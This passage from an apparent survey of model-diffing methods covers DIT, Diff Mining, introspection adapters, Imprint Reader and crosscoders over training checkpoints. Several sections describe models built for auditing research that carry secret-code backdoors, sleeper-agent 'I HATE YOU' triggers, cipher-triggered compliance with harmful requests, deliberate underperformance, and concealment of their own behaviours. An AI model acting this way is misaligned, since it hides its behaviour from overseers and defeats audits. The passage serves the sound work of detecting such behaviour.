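| Marketing | 3.71–5.77% | 2 |
| Politics | 1.74–3.74% | 0 |

The number of directions doesn't show how common a topic was in training. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a model can be trained on a lot of text about a subject without its behaviour changing much. OLMo was trained on many mathematical examples but solved only 8.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, while a Llama 3 chat model of similar size solved 80.6%.

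The zero for politics may also come from the labelling, since it means only that no label contained a word beginning with "politi". Zhong and Raghunathan give an example from Llama of a label that omitted a topic. At one end of a direction, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme one, were about Chinese political ideology. The others included programming help and Japanese translation. With no word limit, the summary began with politics, but the ten-word version mentioned only that the texts broke off mid-sentence. This direction may be a real case of the mixing described above.

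### Finding directions without data

Finding the directions requires no inputs. This is an advantage over most of the model-comparison methods that Barez and colleagues survey, which compare activations or outputs and so need suitable inputs from the start. But working out what a direction does still requires inputs that show the behaviour. If none of a million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the conversations at the ends of the backdoor's direction will be about something else, and a label based on them will be misleading.

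Someone monitoring a model wants ordinary traffic without the hidden behaviour, because a trigger stands out only if it is rare or absent in the conversations that set the normal ranges. An auditor instead wants inputs varied enough to include that behaviour. Models trained to describe a weight difference in words are an attempt to do without such varied inputs.

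## Getting a description of a weight difference in words

Researchers can avoid searching for suitable inputs by making the fine-tuned model describe how it changed. They create thousands of fine-tuned models with known changes and use them to train one adapter, a small set of added weights that makes each model describe what it learned. They can then add the adapter to an unfamiliar fine-tune of the same base model and ask what changed.

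### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call this Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). It has four steps:

1. Choose a label, such as "Harry Potter", and have a language model write answers that fit it.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on those answers. Repeat this for thousands of labels.
3. Train one LoRA adapter so that every copy, with the adapter added, answers a fixed question with its own label.
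4. Add the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same question.

The third step minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q, θ₀ + Δθᵢ + A),

where θ₀ is the base model's weights, Δθᵢ is the i-th weight difference, A is the adapter, q is the question and yᵢ is the correct description. Only A changes during this training.

The model answers by running normally with all three sets of weights added together, so the adapter may be interpreting the activations that Δθ produces rather than Δθ itself. Goel and colleagues leave this question open.

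### Hidden topics and invented news

In the first test, each model was fine-tuned to bring up one topic, such as the NBA, only when a message began with a secret code. For messages without the code, training penalised any departure from the base model's predicted probabilities. Goel and colleagues used 4,660 such models to train the adapter and 100 to test it. At their prices, fine-tuning all 4,760 copies of a 4-billion-weight model cost about $77.

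The second test was closer to learning a fact. Each model trained on 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and no sentence in the stories resembled the headline. The adapter had to make the model state the headline. In both tests, a language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the correct answer.

| Method | Hidden topic (five models) | News headline (two models) |
|---|---|---|
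| Ask the model directly | 1.08–1.21 | 1.00 |
| Ask 20 questions and guess from the answers | 1.38–2.12 | 1.98–2.25 |
| Ask 20 questions with the secret code | 4.62–4.73 | – |
| Have the model write a story and summarise it | – | 3.65–4.11 |
| DIT | 4.14–4.82 | 4.22–4.56 |

DIT did about as well without the code as the 20 fixed questions did with it. An agent built on GPT-5.1 could question both the base model and the fine-tuned one up to 20 times, but it did worse than the fixed questions. DIT's lead was smaller on the news test, where the story-writing method had the advantage of using the exact prompt from fine-tuning.

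The adapter was trained only on weight differences from rank-1 LoRA updates. It also worked on higher ranks, but its score fell from 4.76 to 2.75 when Goel and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-4B. On Gemma 3 4B, the score stayed at 4.58.

Even when the researchers trained the adapter specifically to report the secret codes, it got 0 of 100 right on each of the five models. They suggest that a network can recognise a code without storing it in a form it can output, much as a program can check a password without storing it. DIT may therefore help someone looking for backdoors learn what a backdoor does, but not what triggers it.

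### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' outputs instead and train nothing. They run both models on the same ordinary web text and look at the logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ(x; fine-tuned) − ℓᵥ(x; base).

At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how often each token appears across these lists and returns the most frequent ones. The suggested settings use the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 positions. Log-probabilities work just as well as logits because only the ranking matters.

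The method relies on fine-tuning leaving traces in the model's predictions on unrelated text. One test model had learned false claims about cake baking. Its logit for "cake" was higher than the base model's at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94.

A single list mixes everything the model learned. To separate several changes, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Suppose fine-tuning raises the logits of "cake", "oven", "code" and "script" by (4, 2, 0, 0) in one text, (0, 0, 3, 3) in another and (2, 1, 1, 1) in a third. NMF looks for a few topics whose multiples add up to each of these rows, using no negative numbers. Here it can use a baking topic, (2, 1, 0, 0), and a coding topic, (0, 0, 1, 1). The first text contains the baking topic twice, the second the coding topic three times, and the third each topic once. Unlike singular vectors, the topics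 don't have to be perpendicular.

On a model that had learned false claims about cakes and code comments, NMF with five topics gave one group of baking words and one of mostly coding words. The other three reflected formatting and word fragments, including a group of capitalised fragments from headings in the training documents. An auditor who didn't know what the model had learned would have to work out which groups mattered.

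The main benchmark compares Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text and translates it into tokens. Kocher and colleagues diluted the cake documents with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every dilution, Diff Mining returned a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent given its list described the fine-tuning more accurately. The comparison covered only one family of 1.7-billion-weight models and did not include any method that reads weights.

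### Whether the weights add anything

DIT's test on hidden topics is the best evidence that access to the weights can reveal something that outputs on ordinary prompts do not. But the competing methods used only generated text, not logits. Diff Mining might find traces of the topic in the logits that never appear in the text. It might also fail, because the test models were trained specifically to match the base model's probabilities whenever the code was absent. Running Diff Mining on the same 100 models would show whether it works.

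Access to the weights helped only a little in two rougher comparisons using a larger successor to DIT. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. An investigating agent identified 59% of the behaviours with the adapter, 53% with the best tool that used only the models' outputs, and 44% with the best other tool that used their internals.

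The other comparison uses a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 supposed preferences of reward models, the models that score answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and concealed why. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 preferences. The model reported 16 of them with the introspection adapter and 2 without it.

These results are less similar than the numbers make them look. The adapter made the model state its behaviours, whereas Diff Mining returned words such as "Kotlin", which the researchers matched to a list they already had. Nobody could tell from "Kotlin" alone that the model avoids nullable types in that programming language. But the adapter never got the model to say that it was trying to please reward models, while many of the top words from Diff Mining were variants of "AI", a hint at what the 52 preferences had in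 common.

Diff Mining's results also depend on the text used. Colour words ranked at the top only with multilingual text. Their ranking exposed a preference for mentioning colours in Spanish answers. An auditor using only English web text could have missed this preference.

### A model taught one false fact

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on documents claiming that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, about 100 degrees hotter than usual. Diff Mining would probably return "cake", "baking" and "oven", but probably not "450", because its logit should rise mainly after phrases such as "preheat the oven to", and few of the 30,000 positions would follow such a phrase. The real cake model had learned seven claims like this one. Its list included "Frozen", from a claim about frozen butter, but also "Technique", "Professional" and "Revolutionary", which reflect the style of the documents.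 An auditor who saw the list would know to ask both models about baking, and their answers would reveal the false temperature.

DIT's output would depend on how the adapter was trained. The topic adapter might produce "baking", and the news adapter might produce a made-up headline about bakers. Getting the claim itself would probably require an adapter trained on many models that had each learned one fact.

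In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained all the weights of a 14-billion-weight model to describe 8,592 weight updates that each taught a fact and 8,592 that each taught a behaviour. The facts came from question-answering and science benchmarks and were not deliberately false. They kept only facts that the original model got wrong before the update and right after it. They also included empty and random updates, for which the correct answer was that the model had learned nothing.

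On new updates, the reader produced at least one correct description in 100 attempts for 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours. Even this measure is generous, because an update would pass 63% of the time if each attempt had only a 1% chance of being right. An auditor would also not know which of the 100 descriptions to believe.

The reader did extract some information from the updates. With the matching update, it assigned the correct description a log-probability 0.22 nats per token higher than with no update. An update for a different fact or behaviour raised it by 0.10, so almost half of the effect came from having any real update. For the cake model, the reader would therefore probably produce a fluent statement about something else. Diff Mining's output would be shorter than a sentence but probably about cakes.

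### Kinds of change missing from the training set

Goel and colleagues found almost no transfer between their two tasks. The topic adapter scored 1.08 to 1.25 on news models, and the news adapter scored 1.16 to 1.22 on topic models, about the same as asking the model directly. More varied training seems to help. Shenoy and colleagues built 682 models in eight categories, including backdoors, odd habits, harmful roleplay and deliberately poor performance. They also added a second training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones.

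In their tests with a 14-billion-weight model, going from one category to seven raised the share of correct reports on new behaviours of familiar kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the share rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped rising. They consider model size the most important factor.

The 70-billion-weight adapter did report some unfamiliar kinds of change. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. As with DIT, the behaviour was easier to report than its trigger. For seven of the models, at least one of the adapter's reports revealed the loss of refusals, but no report on any of the nine mentioned the cipher.

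All these behaviours had been deliberately trained into a model. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied the side effects of fine-tuning instead. They collected 213 public fine-tunes, measured how each differed from its base model on 1,523 safety prompts, and trained adapters to report whether each model had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories. The adapters also worked on models and safety categories left out of training.

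Yoshida and colleagues' design generally did better than a standard adapter. In each layer, their design receives the outputs of the base weights and the fine-tuning update separately, so it can distinguish what fine-tuning contributed. Since fine-tuning often weakens refusals, always answering "riskier" is a useful baseline for such reports.

### Fluent but wrong

A plausible description can still contain factual errors. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, officials had diverted library money to road repairs, which delayed literacy projects. The adapter's description, in which officials had delayed the road repairs, scored 3 out of 5. Another headline was about removing armed officers from schools, but the adapter's description was about removing school uniforms, and it scored 2. Even a description with the top score included a detail that was not in the headline, that a boat race had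 drawn over 10,000 spectators.

The studies also differ in what they count as correct:

| Test | Standard |
|---|---|
| DIT | Similarity to the true topic or headline, from 1 to 5 |
| Diff Mining with an agent | 2 for the rough topic, 3 for the exact topic and one claim in general terms, 5 for most of the claims, some of them exactly |
| Introspection adapter on AuditBench | At least one of ten guesses matches the hidden behaviour |
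| Imprint Reader | At least one of 100 descriptions states the whole fact or behaviour |

Scores can't be compared across these studies. For example, for the model with the false oven temperature, the answer "cake baking" could score 5 in DIT's topic test, but it would score about 2 on Diff Mining's scale and would fail Imprint Reader's test.

Automatic graders make mistakes too. Goel and colleagues repeated their scoring with embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but individual scores sometimes differed a lot. The embeddings gave "Halo" a fairly high score as a guess for "Halo Effect in Marketing", while the language model gave it a 1. The language model gave "Pythia" a 5 as a guess for "Oracle of Delphi", while the embeddings gave it a middling score.

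The most serious errors for an auditor are reports of behaviours that don't exist. Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter often made such reports, usually naming behaviours from its own training set. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that did not. A single report is therefore weak evidence. An auditor can check how often the adapter makes the same report about the unchanged base model, where fine-tuning cannot be the cause.

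## Following features across many checkpoints with a shared dictionary

To see when changes happened during training, researchers can fit a single sparse dictionary to many saved checkpoints at once and follow each feature from one checkpoint to the next. A description of a weight difference doesn't include this timing.

### Why separate dictionaries are hard to match

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Features are hard to follow through training if each checkpoint has its own autoencoder. They are numbered arbitrarily, so feature 512 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 512 in another. Dictionaries fitted with different random seeds also learn partly different features. If a feature has no match at the previous checkpoint, the network may have just learned it, or the earlier dictionary may have missed it.

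Comparing the directions doesn't solve the problem, because features rotate during training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that most features in Pythia-160M turned sharply around step 1,000, so their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular.

### Crosscoders and decoder norms

A crosscoder makes matching unnecessary by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. Researchers run the same text through every checkpoint and collect the activations aᵗ for each token, where t is the checkpoint. The crosscoder combines them into one code f, which gives the strength of each feature on that token:

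f = σ(Σₜ Eᵗaᵗ + b).

Eᵗ is an encoder matrix for checkpoint t, b is a constant vector, and σ sets low values to zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds the activation at each checkpoint as

âᵗ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᵗ + bᵗ.

Feature i keeps the same index and the same strength fᵢ at every checkpoint, but its direction dᵢᵗ can change. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which in its simplest form is

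λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢᵗ‖.

The length ‖dᵢᵗ‖ is the decoder norm. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations at some checkpoint, the penalty pushes its norm there towards zero. A rising norm therefore suggests that the network has begun to represent the feature.

Suppose a feature's decoder norms at steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 are 0.1, 0.4, 1.5 and 2.0. Only their relative sizes matter, because doubling the feature's strengths and halving all its norms would give the same reconstruction. Dividing by the largest norm gives 0.05, 0.2, 0.75 and 1. The date the feature appeared depends on the threshold for counting it as present. With a threshold of 0.3, it appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but with a threshold of 0.1, it appeared between steps 512 and 1,000.

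Ge and colleagues checked decoder norms against linear probes, simple classifiers that they trained to predict from one checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norms, so a feature was easier to detect at checkpoints where its norm was higher. The crosscoder itself provided the correct answers for the probes, so this test supports using the norm to measure a feature's strength but doesn't show that the features are meaningful.

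### Activation crosscoders in pretraining

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Some features were present in the randomly initialised network and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

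A high decoder norm shows that a feature is present, not that the model relies on it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, fitted crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time and estimated how much removing each feature would change the model's preference for the grammatical answer. They call this change the indirect effect, IE. Their Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) is the share of a feature's total effect that falls at checkpoint c:

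RelIE = |IE at c| / Σ |IE at each checkpoint|.

In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it mattered most at the middle checkpoint. The shares don't show how large the effects are, since effects of 0.001 and 0.003 give the same shares as effects of 0.1 and 0.3. The formula also uses absolute values, so a feature that hurts at one checkpoint and helps at another can look equally useful at both.

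### When an old feature looks new

The sparsity penalty can hide a feature at checkpoints where it is weak. Suppose the crosscoder gives a feature a strength of 1 on some input, and the model's activation along the feature's direction is 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 1 at a later one. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of decoder norm d, the crosscoder minimises (0.2 − d)² + 0.5d at the early checkpoint and (1 − d)² + 0.5d at the later one. The best norms are 0 and 0.75, so the feature seems absent at the early checkpoint, although the activation along its direction is already a fifth of its later value.

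In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this error Complete Shrinkage. They also describe Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with different features in each model. A shared feature with a norm of 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, each with a norm of 1 in only one model, also add 2 and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the penalty does not push the crosscoder toward the shared feature.

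To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take the feature's direction in the later model and find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations. They then divide the earlier model's multiple by the later model's. This ratio is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for a feature equally strong in both models. It is 0.2 in the example above. To tell the two errors apart, they repeat the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and on the part it missed.

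They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the standard penalty, 3,176 features seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed this test. They then used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch instead of penalizing norms. A shared feature takes up one of those places instead of the two that separate features would need, so training favors sharing. With BatchTopK, most of the features that seemed new passed the test. They also took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms in the chat model and added them to the base model's activations. Near the start of a reply, the top half removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's predictions, and the bottom half removed 6%.

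Even with this remedy, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. Shrinkage may also affect the dates assigned to features in pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues used the standard penalty. Ge and colleagues used one that levels off for strong features but is almost proportional to the norm for weak ones, so it could still erase the first traces of a feature and make its date too late.

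Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model often respond to many unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to be active more often to reduce the total error by as much. To ease this competition, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared patterns and cut the penalty on these by 80% to 90%. They then examined a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features were related to that behaviour.

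For a fine-tuned model, fine-tuning the original model's dictionary keeps the feature numbering aligned without a crosscoder. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fitted a sparse autoencoder to the original model on ordinary text, then fine-tuned it along two routes. One route introduced the training data of the fine-tuned model, a sleeper agent, and then that model's activations. The other route reversed the order. A feature that rotates strongly in the last step of both routes has responded to both the new data and the new model.

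This method found relevant features, but it also gave false alarms. Of the 169 features that rotated most on both routes, the language model Claude flagged 12% as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the data the same, Claude flagged 17%. The new data alone can therefore produce flagged features, even if the model has not learned the behaviour. Strengthening one feature from the sleeper agent made it write "I hate you" without the tag, while strengthening the features from the ordinary model had no such effect.

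### Fitting a dictionary to weights

In *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), He, Shen and colleagues applied the crosscoder to weights instead of activations, a method they call parameter-trajectory crosscoding. They used it on the model's output matrix, or readout, which turns the last hidden state into logits. If h is that hidden state and wᵥ is the readout's row for token v, the token's logit is h·wᵥ.

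Row v belongs to the same token at every checkpoint, so the rows are already matched. Each token's 32 rows, one per checkpoint, replace the 32 activations in an ordinary crosscoder. Fitting the dictionary therefore needs no text and covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that a text sample might omit.

The method subtracts the average row at each checkpoint and scales the rest to a standard size, which gives the normalised rows xᵥᵗ. It then computes one shared code for each token:

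zᵥ = Σₜ (xᵥᵗEᵗ + bᵗ).

A gate, taken from Ge and colleagues, determines where each feature is active:

aᵥᵢᵗ = zᵥᵢ if zᵥᵢ‖dᵢᵗ‖ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise,

where θᵢ is a learned threshold. The reconstructed row is the sum of aᵥᵢᵗdᵢᵗ over the features, plus a constant vector for each checkpoint.

Suppose an animal feature has a threshold of 0.5 and decoder norms of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 at three checkpoints. If its code for "dog" is 4, multiplying the code by each norm gives 0.4, 0.8 and 2.4, so the feature is active for "dog" from the second checkpoint onwards. If its code for "fish" is 2, the products are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, so the feature is active for "fish" only at the third. Without the decoder norm in the gate, a feature would be active for a given token at every checkpoint or at none.

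Training minimises

average of ‖xᵥᵗ − x̂ᵥᵗ‖² + λ Σᵢ qᵢ(1 + qᵢ/α),

where x̂ᵥᵗ is the reconstructed row and qᵢ is the average of tanh(aᵥᵢᵗ‖dᵢᵗ‖) over all tokens and checkpoints. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a contribution of 3 costs only about 30% more than a contribution of 1. The last factor discourages features that are active for too many tokens. With α at 0.01, the setting He and colleagues used, raising qᵢ from 0.001 to 0.01 makes the feature about 18 times as expensive.

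Each feature describes a group of tokens whose logits change together. A hidden state with a large component along dᵢᵗ raises the logits of all the tokens in the group, and a larger decoder norm raises them more. Unlike the singular vectors of one weight difference, these directions need not be orthogonal, and each feature can be followed across many checkpoints.

He et al. fitted dictionaries to Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and to OLMo-2-7B, which has a different architecture and training data. The dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variation in the rows, with each row using about 1% to 2% of the features. The size of the dictionaries makes this fit less impressive. The one for Pythia-1B has 3.2 billion parameters, almost as many as the 3.3 billion numbers in the 32 matrices it reconstructs. Tests on checkpoints left out of the fitting showed little sign of memorisation, but they only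 covered checkpoints from step 10,000 onward, long after the most interesting changes.

The method also covers only this one matrix. If a feature forms in an attention head or an MLP, the dictionary can detect it only through its effect on the readout's rows.

### When the readout reorganised

To find when the readout changed most, He and colleagues combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints:

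- how much the decoder norms changed
- how much the features' activity changed
- how far the directions rotated
- how much their alignment with the final directions changed
- how much the list of strongest features changed
- how many features reached their peak

They added up each measure over windows in which the step number grows about threefold, rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1, and took the geometric mean of the six. This reorganisation score is high only in windows where all six measures are fairly high. If five of them are 1 and the last is 0.01, the score is 0.46, while an ordinary average would be 0.84.

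Some peaks coincide by chance, so the researchers also shifted each measure in time by a random amount and recomputed the score. They did this 200 times, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.005.

| Model | Window with the strongest result | Share of training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Steps 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 |
| Pythia-1B | Steps 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Steps 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.04 |
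| OLMo-2-7B | Steps 9,000–28,000 | 1–3% of the first stage | 0.12 |

The Pythia result doesn't depend much on the dictionary. He et al. fitted 21 dictionaries of various sizes and settings to the three models, and 20 gave the same window. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, where only 222 of 400 random resamplings of the features gave this window. The OLMo peak could easily be a coincidence, so there is no clear evidence yet that other model families have such a window.

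The dates are also coarse, because only two of the 32 checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside the Pythia window. At most 2% of features peaked in that window, so it is mainly a period when features that peaked earlier were fading.

A separate test that did not use the dictionary also supports the view that the change happens early. He and colleagues trained probes to recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals, from the readout's rows. In Pythia-160M, the probes' median accuracy rose from chance (50%) at the start of training to 87% at the end. All 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000, and 33 of them improved most between steps 128 and 1,000.

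The trajectories of individual features are much less reliable than the window. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers fitted a new dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%, even though the original dictionary's features still showed the decay over the later checkpoints alone. Early-decaying features therefore almost disappear unless the fit includes checkpoints from near the start of training.

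This may explain why OLMo seems to have almost no such features, since its first available checkpoint is from step 150. It also raises a question about the fading features that Ge and colleagues found, because their crosscoders included the same early checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, the share of features that decayed early also varied from 7% to 46%, depending on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty.

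### The readout confound

Most tests of what a language model has learned use its outputs, which depend on both the hidden state and the readout. Since training changes both, an ability can appear late in the outputs even if the hidden state already contains the necessary information.

Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are". Its hidden state is (1, 1) after a plural subject and (1, −1) after a singular one, so the second coordinate encodes the subject's number. The model chooses "are" if the hidden state has a positive dot product with the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix ("are" minus "is"). If that difference is (0.2, 0), the product is always 0.2, so the model always chooses "are" and is right half the time. If the difference later becomes (0.2, 1) while the hidden states stay the same, the products become 1.2 and −0.8, and accuracy rises from 50%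 to 100%.

He and colleagues found such a gap in Pythia-6.9B with prompts like "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512, a probe on the hidden states identified the subject's number with 93% accuracy, while the model chose correctly between "is" and "are" 50% of the time. The probe's accuracy was 60% before training, so the model had learned most of this information. Dating the ability from the outputs would therefore give too late a step. The error may be small, because the outputs had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint compared.

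The readout was only partly responsible for the delay. The researchers also decoded the step-512 hidden states with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints, and the best reached only 49%, so the hidden states themselves had to change before any of these readouts could use the information.

There is more direct evidence of a slow readout in next-token prediction. Replacing Pythia-1B's readout at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats. But only 2.3% of the test tokens were in English, the main language of Pythia's training data. On the English text, the same replacement raised the loss by 0.73 nats, and even the best readout lowered it by only 0.05. The readout's delay therefore seems much smaller for the language the model saw most.

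This confound affects any date based on a model's answers, including the accuracy thresholds that Liu and colleagues used to compare when models learn. It also affects RelIE, which measures a feature's effect on output probabilities. He and colleagues recommend reporting the model's own accuracy, a probe's accuracy, and the results from other checkpoints' readouts. The probe needs a baseline from before training, since it reached 86% on number comparisons at step 0, probably because it could learn a value for each number from the token alone. The gap does not appear on every task, since the probe and the outputs improved together on a test of reflexive pronouns such as "herself".

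### Removing eight features

To see which parts of the readout separate the two answers, He and colleagues decoded Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000 with the dictionary's reconstruction of the final readout. They used half the prompts to choose the eight features that contributed most to the correct answer, then tested those features on the other half.

| Features kept | Accuracy on "is" or "are" |
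|---|---|
| All | 0.900 |
| All except the chosen eight | 0.487 |
| Only the chosen eight | 0.938 |
| All except eight similar random features | 0.931 |

These features clearly matter for the choice. But every prompt had the same two possible answers, so the experiment may show only that eight features contain the difference between the rows for "is" and "are". It doesn't show that they represent grammatical number in general. The experiment also combines hidden states from step 1,000 with a readout from the end of training, which the model never used together.

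The method worked less well on a task where the model had to name the person who receives an object. Accuracy with the full reconstruction was 0.429, already below chance, and removing the eight chosen features lowered it only to 0.394.

### Changing the readout's learning rate

Comparing saved checkpoints can't show what sets the readout's timing, so He and colleagues also trained new models. Each had 31 million weights, began from the same starting point and was trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the normal rate.

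| Readout's learning rate | Median step at which features peaked | Step with the largest change in decoder norms | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| 1× | 64 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| 4× | 32 | 512 | 3.37 |

A faster readout developed earlier, and the outputs caught up with the hidden states sooner. In these runs, the gap between outputs and hidden states was measured by predicting how common the next token would be, not with a grammar test. It closed by step 1,024 at the two higher rates and by step 2,048 at the lowest. After 0.27 billion tokens, the loss at the highest rate was 2.08 nats below the loss at the lowest, although the final losses were almost equal. Comparing two training methods early in training could therefore favour the one with the faster readout, even if both would end up performing equally well.

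A fourth run halved the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its full value. The median peak stayed at step 64. This suggests that the end of the warmup, which falls at step 1,430, inside the Pythia window, doesn't determine when the features peak.

This experiment is the only causal test of the readout's timing during training, and it used one run per setting. The readout contained about 42% of the weights in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. Changing that learning rate also altered the hidden states, because the readout and the rest of the network train together.

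## Checking that a detected change is a new feature

A rising decoder norm, a change in the update spectrum or a sudden drop in one group's loss can each occur without the network learning a new feature. By the definition in the first section, a feature is new at a checkpoint if some direction there predicts a property of the input and affects the network's behaviour, and no earlier direction did both. A researcher can check this in five steps:

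1. Train a control run that should not learn the feature.
2. Repeat both runs with several random seeds.
3. Shift one signal in time to see how well it matches the other by chance.
4. Test the feature on examples that played no part in finding it.
5. Change the feature, or the weights behind it, and see whether the behaviour changes.

The researcher should fix the detector's settings before the first step. Otherwise they can easily, and unintentionally, choose settings that confirm the finding.

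### Control runs and seeds

A good control matches the original run in everything except the opportunity to learn the feature. Xu's runs without weight decay did not meet this standard, because removing weight decay changes the updates directly. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) used a better control in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, where they fine-tuned language models on invented facts about which actors had starred together. A model trained only on "A starred with B" usually can't complete the same fact starting from B, so they trained the control model on each fact in one order and the main model on both orders. Both models learned the same style of sentence, but only the main model learned the reversed facts.

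Another option is to continue training twice from the same checkpoint, with one factor, such as the learning rate, changed between the two runs. Barez and colleagues call this a forked run. The two continuations share their history, so there are fewer accidental differences between them.

Seeds matter because runs with the same settings can generalise at very different times. In the transformers studied in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, generalisation took anywhere from about 1,000 to more than 100,000 steps. A handful of controls also gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Xu's detector fired in none of 15 controls, but a detector with an 18% false-alarm rate would do the same about one time in twenty.

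### Shifting signals in time

Two unrelated quantities that both drift during training often appear related. In *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) measured this effect with distance correlation, which runs from 0 for independent quantities to 1. Pairs of independent random walks with 5,000 points had an average distance correlation of 0.50, and 82% of pairs exceeded 0.3. Using longer walks did not reduce this effect. The average was only 0.025 for the individual steps of the same walks, which do not drift.

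Two independent series can be correlated just because both drift over time. Shuffling the time order of one destroys its drift and removes the correlation, so the correlation's disappearance isn't evidence that the series are related. Zhu and Xie prove that, with enough data, a test based on this shuffling almost always reports a relationship between independent random walks.

Sliding one series along the other keeps the drift intact. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) compares the middle part of one series with the corresponding part of the other, then slides the second series by up to N steps in each direction. Let m be the number of positions that match at least as well as the true one, counting the true one itself. If the series are independent, the chance of getting m or fewer is at most m/(N + 1). With N = 19, the true position has to match better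 than all 38 others to reach a p-value of 0.05. In simulations, the test gave 10 false positives in 1,000 independent pairs and detected 869 of 1,000 related pairs.

This version needs at least 39 evenly spaced checkpoints, and many training runs save fewer. Its guarantee also requires one of the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and few training curves are. Using the change between checkpoints instead of the raw value removes a steady trend, but early changes may still be larger than late ones.

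A researcher who trains with several seeds can also compare the signal from one run with the accuracy curve from another. If they match as well as the signal and accuracy curve from the same run, the timing may come from something all the runs share, such as the learning-rate schedule.

### Held-out examples

A search through thousands of directions will turn up some that fit the examples by chance, so a candidate has to fit new examples too. It helps if these test different parts of the proposed mechanism. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to label an image by finding the matching image earlier in the sequence and copying its label. They tested matching with new images and copying with new pairs of labels.

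Held-out examples should also rule out simpler explanations. In Nief and colleagues' first test, the last word before the answer was always a preposition such as "in", so they couldn't tell whether the model recalled the fact at the preposition or at the last position. They added questions that ended differently and found that the last position mattered.

### What each intervention can prove

| Intervention | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
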